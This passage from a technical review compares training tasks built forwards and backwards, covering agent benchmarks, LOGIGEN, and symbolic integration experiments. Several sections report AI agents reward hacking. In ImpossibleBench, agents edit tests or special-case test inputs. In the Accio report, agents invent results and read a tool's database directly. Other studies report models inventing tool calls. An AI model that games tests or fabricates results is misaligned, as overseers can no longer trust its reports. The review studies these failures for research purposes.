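| TEV | Final result and progress | 0.29 | 0.11 |

With the same reward, TEV's tasks beat the two alternatives by only 0.01 to 0.02 and left the model no better than before training. The improvement came with the progress reward, which depends on the hidden world. The experiment therefore supports using the two together, but gives little evidence that keeping the parts consistent improves training by itself. The scores are consistent with a test of 18 tasks, in which case the rise from 0.06 to 0.11 would be one more task solved.

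### What exploitable tasks do in training

Reinforcement learning makes a successful exploit more common. It can also affect behavior beyond the exploited tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack rewards in real coding environments also became misaligned in other settings.

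*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which Rajan's audit cites, reports a preregistered experiment that found almost no harm from weak tests. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from about 105 generated tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the copy with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on held-out problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

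The weak tests still inflated the model's reward by 8.37 points. In an exploratory review, Zhang found that about 48% of the suspicious passes came from programs that were actually wrong. The rest mostly reflected faults in the stronger tests. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found no meaningful loss.

These results need not conflict with Anthropic's, because the models were rewarded for different behaviour. Anthropic's model had learned to cheat, while Zhang's wrong programs looked like genuine attempts at the task. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, which didn't become more common during training. Rewarding a mistake that happens to pass does little to train a model to search for weaknesses in the tests.

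The two studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang tested programming ability, which could stay the same while a model's behavior got worse. A small model writing short programs has few opportunities to find elaborate exploits, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The effect on ability may also depend on which errors are rewarded. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which consistently rewarding particular wrong answers sometimes caused training to collapse.

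*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, September 2026) is a report on Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work. The team found that some of its generated tasks asked for things the environment couldn't provide. One kind required the agent to interpret images but gave it no working image service. Agents invented plausible results, and the checker sometimes rewarded them. A reference solution would expose this fault only if it was written and run with just the information and tools the agent has. Validating a task with hints has the same weakness.

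Selecting tasks by pass rate can then favour broken ones. One task required a tool that didn't work, and some attempts passed by reading the tool's database directly. A filter like ToolSpace's, which kept tasks solved once or twice in 16 attempts, discards an impossible task if every attempt fails. But if a shortcut works in 10% of attempts, the filter keeps the task about 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning then rewards only the attempts that used the shortcut.

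The Accio Team now applies the same restrictions and trajectory checks when it selects tasks as when it trains on them. In its latest audit of 4,352 trajectories, it confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at one task. It concludes that, for a model of this size, the hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and grading rather than strategic deception.

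## LOGIGEN: the charge that successful paths teach too little

A task can have a clear instruction and a sound checker and still give an agent no practice at handling trouble. *LOGIGEN*, which researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University released in March 2026, makes three objections to reverse construction:

- Models copy tool calls without meeting the error messages and changed records that real execution produces.
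- The data favour "happy paths", on which every call succeeds, and rarely include a customer with too little money or a request that the rules forbid.
- Nothing checks whether the environment ends in the right state.

### Which objections hold

The complaints about feedback and final states fit some older datasets, such as ToolACE, which checks the form of its calls but doesn't compare database states. They don't fit AgentScaler, although LOGIGEN cites it as an example of the approach it criticises. LOGIGEN's own comparison table lists AgentScaler as having both execution and state checks. EnvFactory's reference calls also come from execution, in a setup that Xu and colleagues modelled on the one they use for reinforcement learning.

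In reinforcement learning, the agent gets an error as feedback whenever one of its own calls fails, however the task was made. The complaint about feedback therefore applies to imitating recorded calls, not to writing the request after the solution.

The bias towards successful paths is harder to dismiss. If a program samples a call that cancels a shipped order, the call fails, and a pipeline like ToolSpace backs up and tries another. It therefore never produces a task in which a customer wants to cancel a shipped order. Comparing the agent's final state with the target doesn't correct this bias, because the target is whatever state the successful calls produced.

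*LOGIGEN* doesn't measure this bias, but *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of its own 34,772 conversations that had passed its checks, only 10.0% contained a usable decision after a real error, and 40.9% contained at most two usable decisions of any kind. It gives no matching figures for tasks that began with a request. Any collection that keeps only successes will tend to lose failures, so filtering may contribute as much to the shortage as building the tasks backwards.

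### Starting one booking below the limit

LOGIGEN tries to produce tasks in which the rules get in the way. Its pipeline has three stages, all run by language models:

1. The Architect expands a few business rules into a written policy, then turns the policy into database tables and triggers. A trigger is a small program that the database runs whenever someone changes a record. It can reject the change or update related records.
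2. The Set Designer fills the database with records close to the rules' limits. If a rule allows *N* of something, it starts the customer at *N* − 1. It also adds tempting wrong options and customers who lack the rank for what they want.
3. The Explorer consists of two agents. A Consultant reads the policy and the records and lists what is possible. A Client picks a goal from the list and makes vague or changing requests, which the Consultant tries to carry out. When the database rejects a change, the Consultant explains why and offers alternatives.

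The policy in LOGIGEN's published example, a company travel portal, allows three active flights per trip. Suppose Ana's trip has two, and she asks for a backup flight home and then for a side trip:

| Action | Database's response | Active flights |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2 |
| Add the backup flight | Accepted | 3 |
| Add the side trip | Rejected: at most three flights per trip | 3 |
| Cancel the backup flight, as Ana chooses | Accepted, with a full refund | 2 |
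| Add the side trip | Accepted | 3 |

A pipeline that records only working calls might have produced a task with just the first addition, which never meets the limit.

The published triggers don't enforce this policy. One trigger rejects a new flight if a stored counter has reached three, but adding a flight doesn't raise the counter. The trigger that recalculates it runs only when a booking's status changes. If Ana's flights are cheap enough to need no approval, the counter stays at two and the database accepts the fourth flight. The pipeline has an agent compare the triggers with the policy, and it evidently missed this. The team argues that triggers are safer than checks inside individual functions because a programmer can forget to write those checks, but a model generating triggers can also omit one that is needed.

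Starting next to a limit doesn't guarantee that the task will reach it either. In the published task, a director adds one flight and one hotel to an approved trip and asks for nothing that the rules forbid. Such tasks may not be typical, since 3,203 of what appear to be 10,000 labelled tasks are tagged for falling back on a second or third choice.

LOGIGEN describes its method as forward synthesis, but the method only partly departs from reverse construction. The Client chooses a goal before anyone knows the steps. However, the pipeline writes the final task description from the finished conversation, removing tool names and identifiers, and saves the database at the end of that conversation as the target state. The description and the target state therefore both come from a path that already worked.

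The method also shares that approach's weaknesses. The policy permits an agent to keep Ana's backup flight and open a second trip for the side journey. Unless her script rules this out, an agent that does so meets her request but fails the state comparison. A strong model attempting the finished tasks to produce demonstrations reached the target 74.2% of the time. The failures could be the model's own mistakes or valid alternatives like the second trip.

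The Client also picks from options that the Consultant has judged feasible, so the pipeline has little room for goals that an agent should refuse. LOGIGEN's progress measure for reinforcement learning would handle them poorly as well. It counts the database rows that differ from the target, *D*, and compares them with the number that differed at the start, *D*₀:

progress = 1 − min(*D*, *D*₀) ÷ (*D*₀ + ε)

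where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right response is to change nothing, *D*₀ is 0 and progress stays at 1 whatever the agent does. An agent that makes a forbidden booking would still fail the final check, but this measure wouldn't identify the booking as the harmful step.

### What produced the 79.5%

LOGIGEN trained two Qwen3 models in two ways and tested them on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that TASTE extends. One version trained on about 3,000 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, while the other trained on 20,000 demonstrations alone.

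| Model size (parameters) | Before training | 3,000 demonstrations | Then reinforcement learning | 20,000 demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30.8% | 53.5% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| 32 billion | 40.7% | 62.7% | 79.5% | 77.5% |

The gains are large, but the demonstrations alone account for most of them. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, which scores 80.4% on the same benchmark, so the smaller models may have improved largely by copying a strong teacher. That could work whether or not the tasks were built backwards from a solution.

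LOGIGEN interprets its lead over other training methods, such as AgentScaler, whose 8-billion-parameter model scores 49.4%, as proof that its design beats reverse synthesis. But the two projects used different data and training procedures, and their simulated customers may have differed too. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for LOGIGEN in both training and testing, which could favour agents that had trained with it.

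The LOGIGEN team trained one agent with a simulated customer whose replies varied little and another with a more varied customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the first agent's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with the customer from training. The second agent's score did not show this drop. LOGIGEN's main models trained with the varied customer, but their headline scores come from tests with the less varied one.

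None of LOGIGEN's ablations isolates the effect of the direction of construction. They compare stages of training, two versions of the learning algorithm and the two kinds of simulated customer, but all of them keep the triggers, the starting states and the Explorer. To test the central claim, the team could build two sets of tasks from the same databases and starting states, one with the Explorer and the other from sampled call chains. It would then need to train identical models on each set, using equal numbers of demonstrations from the same teacher.

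### When every training task has an answer

Successful paths also leave out tasks with no solution, which could teach an agent that a solution always exists. The reward gives it a reason to act that way. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of guessing correctly on a solvable task, and refusing such a task earns nothing. If every task is solvable, guessing is never worse than refusing. If a share *u* of tasks is unsolvable and a correct refusal earns 1, an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart does better by refusing when

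*u* > (1 − *u*)*p*

With *p* = 0.2, this happens when more than a sixth of the tasks are unsolvable. An agent that learns to spot missing information can do better than either fixed policy.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect by having a model remove information from competition mathematics problems, or make it vague, so that no answer followed. One problem asks which number someone erased from a run of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The altered version omits that the run starts at 1, so many answers fit. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

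Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of unanswerable word problems written by people. Afterwards, the rate was 8%. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those:

| Test | Solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
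|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solved GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Solved AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 57% | 50% |

This is good evidence that the mix of solvable and unsolvable problems affects whether a model refuses, but the right mix depends on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed on the mathematics tests with 10% and needed 30%. The experiment also included no answerable factual questions, so the model may have reached 99% by learning to refuse almost any factual question.

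The experiment is weaker evidence about agents, because its models answered in a single response, without tools. People had also written most of the original problems without working backwards from a solution. The experiment shows what can happen when training contains only solvable problems, as it does with reverse construction and most other ways of making training data.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test for agents in *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on synthetic tool tasks, then gave it 296 requests with no tools and another 296 with only an irrelevant tool. The right response was to say that it couldn't help.

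| Training | Invented a tool when it had none | Made an invalid call when given an irrelevant tool | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Both trained versions used the same tasks and reward, so solvable tasks alone can't explain the jump to 90.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute it mainly to reasoning. But the version with reasoning also learned far more from its training, as its reward shows, and may have absorbed more of any habit the tasks encouraged. Training on school mathematics without tools raised the rates too. None of these experiments added unsolvable tasks to the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them how much such tasks would have helped.

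As a separate fix, Yin and colleagues trained the model to prefer honest admissions over invented calls. The rate of invented tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

Hu and colleagues tested EnvFactory's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on reverse-built tasks, on two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which no available function fits the request and the model should call none. It scored 75.0% and 64.5%, while Qwen3-8B without further training scored 83.3% and 72.9%. The second part appears to have 884 questions, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap there.

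But the training tasks may not be the cause. EnvFactory's model ran in thinking mode, and Yin and colleagues found that turning this mode on raised Qwen3-8B's rate of invalid calls with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. Hu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned from successful conversations and scored 89.2% and 72.9%, so training on successes evidently doesn't always make a model too eager to call tools.

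### What agents do with impossible tests

Agents can also cheat when a task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the instructions, either by changing a single expected value or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. A solution that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes has cheated.

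GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when the tests contained one wrong value and 54% when two tests conflicted, although the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. It passed by editing tests, writing code for the exact test cases, or creating objects that counted as equal to anything. On the tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are shorter, it passed only 2.9% when one value was wrong.

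How often the models cheated depended heavily on their options and instructions. When Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest.

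These models are more than a year old, and the experiment doesn't examine how their training caused the behaviour. It shows that an agent may cheat instead of reporting that a task is impossible, but GPT-5 could stop when it had a clear way to do so. This is evidence against GPT-5 having learned to always assume that a task has a solution.

### Building failure into the task

One successful run proves that a task is possible, but after a failed run, some other sequence of actions might still work. To build an infeasible task, the makers need a reason that rules out every sequence. LOGIGEN's triggers could provide one. If the database really rejected any fourth active flight on a trip, no series of calls could put four active flights on Ana's trip.

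*Trajectory2Task* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pipeline can add such requests while still starting from executed calls. An agent first explores the tools, and a model then writes a task from the agent's trajectory. In some versions, the customer withholds information until asked or changes their mind partway through. In others, the customer wants something that the rules or tools don't allow.

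An infeasible task comes with a list of required actions and a list of forbidden ones. If a customer wants to cancel a delivered order, the agent must look up the order and must not call the cancellation tool. An agent that does nothing fails this test, whereas it would pass a final-state check. However, a language model writes both lists, so a mistake could penalise a sensible response. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on successful attempts improved smaller models on all three kinds of task and in domains the models hadn't trained on.

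Trajectory2Gym adds failures that the agent can recover from. Hu and colleagues look for sequences that are rare in their data, such as a failed lookup followed by a question to the customer and a second attempt. For each one, a model writes a request and starting state meant to produce it, and a teacher model carries out the task. The pipeline counts the sequence only if it appears in the record of the teacher's run. During training, the failed call stays in the student's context, but the student learns to imitate only the valid decisions around it.

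Fine-tuning on this data raised the average over three tool-use benchmarks by 16.9 to 29.8 points for five Qwen3 models. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the targeted conversations to the existing pool raised the average from 69.1 to 72.6. This is modest support for adding missing situations, because the expanded pool was also larger and each result comes from one run, in which a single airline task can move the average by 0.56 points. Giving every conversation equal weight in training, which doesn't change the tasks, produced a larger gain of 8.0 points.

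Trajectory2Gym takes training decisions only from conversations that end in success, so it mainly teaches agents to recover. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that agents can't complete. Its benchmark, SynthDCB, simulates devices in homes, cars and phones. Of its 2,560 test tasks, 170 are infeasible and 101 are partly feasible. These tasks request a missing device, an unsupported function, an invalid value or a condition outside the simulator's range.

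If a request asks the agent to cool a bedroom to 22°C by ten o'clock and dim a lamp, but the air conditioner can't cool the room in time, the agent must report the cooling as infeasible, give a reason, and still dim the lamp. The pipeline replays a reference plan that includes these reports, so infeasible tasks also have a recorded correct response. An agent that reported every task as infeasible could pass at most 6.6% of the test.

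| Model | All tasks | Infeasible | Partly feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 63.5% | 75.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0% | 89.2% | 97.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.8% | 60.6% | 41.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra nearly tie overall but differ by 26 points on infeasible tasks, a gap that a test with only solvable tasks would miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra do better on infeasible tasks than on the test as a whole, so strong models can recognise when a request has no solution. SynthDCB makes this easier by giving models a dedicated function for reporting that a task is infeasible. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a model on these tasks, so their results don't show whether adding infeasible requests to training would improve an agent's judgement.

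## Symbolic integration: a controlled test of what building backwards selects

LOGIGEN's experiments never varied the direction of construction by itself. An older experiment, in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), came much closer. Lample and Charton made integration problems both forwards and backwards, trained the same kind of model on each set, and tested every model on both. The models read one formula and wrote another without tools, so they weren't agents.

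### One problem in each direction

Differentiating a function gives its rate of change, and a few fixed rules are enough to differentiate any ordinary formula. Integration reverses this by finding a function from its rate of change. It is much harder, and the integrals of some formulas, such as exp(*x*²), can't be written using ordinary functions.

To make a problem forwards, a program writes a random function and has SymPy, a computer algebra system, integrate it. For *x*³ sin(*x*), the answer is

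−*x*³ cos(*x*) + 3*x*² sin(*x*) + 6*x* cos(*x*) − 6 sin(*x*)

The program discards any function that SymPy can't integrate.

To make a problem backwards, the program writes a random function, such as *x* tan²(*x*), and differentiates it:

(2*x* ÷ cos²(*x*) + tan(*x*)) × tan(*x*)

This derivative becomes the problem, and *x* tan²(*x*) is the reference solution. Differentiation always works, so the method needs no solver.

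Both methods give correct pairs, but they tend to produce different ones. The backward program could produce the problem *x*³ sin(*x*) only by first generating its four-term integral, with the right coefficients, by chance. Lample and Charton put the number of possible expressions at about 10³⁴, so this almost never happens.

They also used a third method based on integration by parts, a textbook rule that derives a new integral from a known one. The average lengths, counted in symbols, were:

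| Method | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 19 | 50 |
| Backward | 70 | 21 |
| Integration by parts | 18 | 26 |

### How the models scored on each other's problems

Each model could offer 50 answers to a problem and got credit if any of them was correct:

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | Integration-by-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
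| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Lample and Charton attribute the low cross-scores to differences in length. A model trained on backward pairs learns that integrating a formula usually makes it shorter, which is wrong for most forward problems. The results for integration by parts fit this explanation, since the problems generated that way are about as short as the forward ones and the forward-trained model solved most of them.

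The training sets differed in more than length. The forward set contains only functions that SymPy can integrate, and SymPy solved only about 30% of the backward test. Some of the forward-trained model's failures may therefore come from never having trained on functions SymPy can't integrate. The backward training set was also twice as large, at 40 million pairs. A cleaner test would match the forward and backward pairs by length and check whether the performance gap closed.

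The choice of test set also affects comparisons with other software. On 500 backward problems, Lample and Charton's model solved 99.6%, while Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. This test favored the model, which had trained on problems from the same generator. A forward test would have been biased toward computer algebra systems, because one of them supplied the answers.

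Later work gives more reason to doubt the near-perfect scores. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) cites an analysis in which up to 74% of test expressions differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) used an automatic search to find many problems that such models fail despite high test scores. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) criticises the length patterns and the near-duplicates, and proposes a new generator. According to the survey, backward-built data for another algebra task, computing Gröbner bases, also has a strong length bias.

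### Adding a few forward examples

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) applied backward construction to finding Lyapunov functions, a problem with no general method of solution. A dynamical system is a set of equations for how quantities change over time, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. It is stable if it stays near its resting point whenever it starts close enough. A Lyapunov function proves stability because, like height above the bottom of a bowl, it is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it never increases as the system moves.

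For example, suppose two quantities *x* and *y* change at the rates −*x* and −*y*. The function *V* = *x*² + *y*² then changes at the rate −2*x*² − 2*y*², which is never positive, so *V* is a Lyapunov function for this system.

Alfarano and colleagues chose a random *V* first and then wrote equations under which *V* never increases. Simply moving straight down the slope of *V* would have turned the task into an easier integration problem, so they varied the downhill motion at random and added sideways motion that leaves *V* unchanged. To prevent solution leakage, they also avoided one standard way of calculating the sideways directions. It would have left the steepness of *V* visible in the equations, and a model could have worked back from that to *V*.

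They made one million polynomial systems this way. For forward data, they generated random polynomial systems and kept those that an existing solver could handle. Some of the forward problems asked for a Lyapunov function and others for a barrier function, which may also be zero away from the resting point. A model trained only on backward data scored nearly 100% on new backward problems but did worse on forward ones. Small additions of forward data helped:

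| Forward examples added to the million | Lyapunov test | Barrier test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% |
| 30 barrier | 75% | 61% |
| 300 barrier | 83% | 89% |
| 30,000 barrier | 89% | 95% |
| 100 Lyapunov | 82% | 29% |
| 10,000 Lyapunov | 86% | 38% |

The 300 barrier examples made up only 0.03% of the training data, yet the barrier score rose by 54 points. Most of that rise probably came from learning a slightly different task, since even 10,000 forward Lyapunov examples barely changed the barrier score. The Lyapunov test gives a fairer estimate of what forward examples add, because its task stayed the same. A few hundred examples raised the Lyapunov score by about ten points.

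Alfarano and colleagues also tested the models on random systems that no solver had screened. On polynomial systems with two or three equations, the backward model with 300 barrier examples solved 11.8%, and a model trained only on forward barrier problems solved 11.7%. With two to five equations, the scores were 10.1% and 8.0%. Many of these systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model failed. But the million backward examples gave little advantage on small systems, where a solver could already supply training examples. Backward data was more useful for non-polynomial systems, where no solver could supply forward examples, and a model trained mostly on backward data solved 12.7% of them.

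Two studies from 2026 suggest that these results don't carry over fully to other problems. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) tested the 2024 model on 109 systems from published control research. It solved 41, compared with 68 for the established solver SOSTOOLS and 92 for their own method, SLyM. They accepted functions that work only in a given region, whereas the 2024 model was trained to find functions that work everywhere, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the model's errors were numerical. When they kept the terms in its formulas and recalculated the coefficients, it solved 59.

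Fine-tuning a small language model on 30,000 of the researchers' own examples, some of them built backwards, helped far more on generated problems than on published ones. The number solved rose from 126 to 297 of 600 generated systems, but only from 78 to 85 of the 109 published ones. The published set left less room for improvement, and the model's earlier training data may have covered some of those systems.

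*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from mixing in forward data. Its model looks for quantities that stay constant as a system changes, such as energy. After training on 340,000 backward examples, the model solved 28.4% of a forward test. Adding 7,000 forward examples raised this to 35.4%. The added examples may have helped less because the researchers had already used about 2,000 forward solutions to make the backward examples resemble the target problems.

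### Why an efficient generator misses some hard problems

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that some bias is unavoidable when a program generates hard yes-or-no problems with their answers. A standard example is deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true or B is false or C is true". A choice that works is a short proof of "yes", but proving "no" may require ruling out every choice.

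This problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The theorem assumes that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that some "no" answers to such problems have no short proof. Most complexity theorists believe this. The theorem also assumes that the generator always gives the right answer and is efficient, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The argument then goes as follows:

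1. The generator makes some random choices and outputs a problem with its answer.
2. Anyone who has a record of those choices can rerun the generator and confirm that it outputs the same problem and answer.
3. The record is therefore a short proof of the answer, whether that answer is "yes" or "no".
4. Some "no" problems have no short proof, so the generator can never produce them.

Yehuda and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the answer is "yes" or "no" is strictly easier for the problems a generator can produce than for the original task. A high score on generated problems therefore doesn't show that a model can solve the original task.

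The proof uses the same idea as replaying a reference solution. But most of the pipelines in the earlier sections make only solvable tasks, and the theorem doesn't rule out a generator that can produce every solvable problem. For the list of conditions, a simple generator can do this by picking true and false values at random, then drawing random conditions that those values satisfy. Every solvable list can come up, but not equally often. Among lists of the same size, one with 1,000 solutions is 1,000 times as likely as one with a single solution, because the generator can reach it from any of the 1,000. Building backwards can thus favour problems with many solutions, which are often easier, even when it excludes no solvable problem.

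Yehuda and colleagues also trained a model to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another. To make the training data, they labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver, then made 99 variants of each pair that kept the same answer. The model scored 94.2% on new problems made the same way. It did worse on a complete set of 537 million small query pairs, where answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. The experiment tests the expansion of solved examples, which isn't quite the same as building problems from solutions.

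Generated data can still be useful. A problem can be easier than an NP-hard one and still be difficult. For example, multiplying two large primes creates a factoring problem with a known answer, and RSA encryption has relied for decades on the difficulty of recovering the primes. Yehuda and colleagues add that many applications need only the easier problems, and that their theorem doesn't limit what a network can learn from suitable data. The theorem applies to any efficient generator of problems with answers, so it doesn't favor forward construction either.

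A model can also learn a general method from a narrow training set. In *What is my math transformer doing?*, Charton (2022) trained models to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. A model trained on the standard kind of random matrix scored between 0% and 39% on six other kinds. A model trained on matrices with more extreme eigenvalues scored 100% on all seven kinds. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because calculating eigenvalues isn't NP-hard, but it shows how much the choice of training examples can matter.

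### Ten moves to travel three squares

Building backwards can also make a task look harder than it is. Suppose a piece on a large grid can move one square in any direction, including diagonally. A program makes ten random moves, and the piece ends up three squares to the right of where it started. The program then sets the task of moving the piece from its starting square to that one. The recorded solution has ten moves, but three are enough.

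A recorded solution of *n* steps therefore gives only an upper bound:

shortest solution ≤ *n*

A longer recording raises the upper bound much faster than it raises the number of steps actually required. On average, ten random moves take the piece about three squares from its start, and forty take it only about six, because many moves cancel out. Agents' tools work differently, but random chains of calls can also contain wasted steps. Keren and colleagues measured their tasks using successful attempts. An attempt that takes fewer steps can lower the upper bound, but it can't rule out an even shorter solution.

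On the grid, three moves are necessary because each move covers at most one square. Software tasks rarely allow such a simple proof. If an agent has 50 possible calls at each step, proving by brute force that a task needs ten calls means ruling out about 2 × 10¹⁵ shorter sequences. The length of the shortest solution is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a three-call task can be hard if the agent has to work out which three calls to make.

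### From formulas to agents

The integration experiment is good evidence that whether problems are built forwards or backwards can change what a model learns, but the size of the effect may be very different for agents. Lample and Charton's models learned integration entirely from generated pairs. An agent usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text about software, so biased tasks may distort its behaviour less.

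The length pattern may also disappear when a language model writes the instruction. The length of a derivative depends on the original function, but a one-sentence instruction can describe a task that takes two calls or fifty. EnvFactory rewrites its requests partly to stop them from listing every step. But rewriting can introduce new patterns, such as the strings of obscure clues in DIVE's questions.

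The final mix of tasks depends on the filters as well as on whether the tasks were built forwards or backwards. A filter might remove pointless chains of calls, but it can't add tasks the generator never produced, such as requests that the rules forbid.

An agent's low score on the other kind of task would also be harder to interpret. In the integration experiment, differentiating an answer shows whether it is right, however the model wrote it. In an agent experiment, a vague instruction or a checker that rejects valid solutions could lower the score even if the agent had learned the right skills.

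Problems written in words are closer to agent tasks than symbolic integration is. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 113,000 problems from 91 starting examples. The problems were about decisions over time, such as how much stock a warehouse should order. Backward construction worked better in small sets because its answers were more reliable, but forward construction became more valuable in larger sets because its problems were more varied. The backward-built problems could still contain errors, since a language model wrote the text. The trained model also only had to turn each description into a mathematical model and solve it with code.
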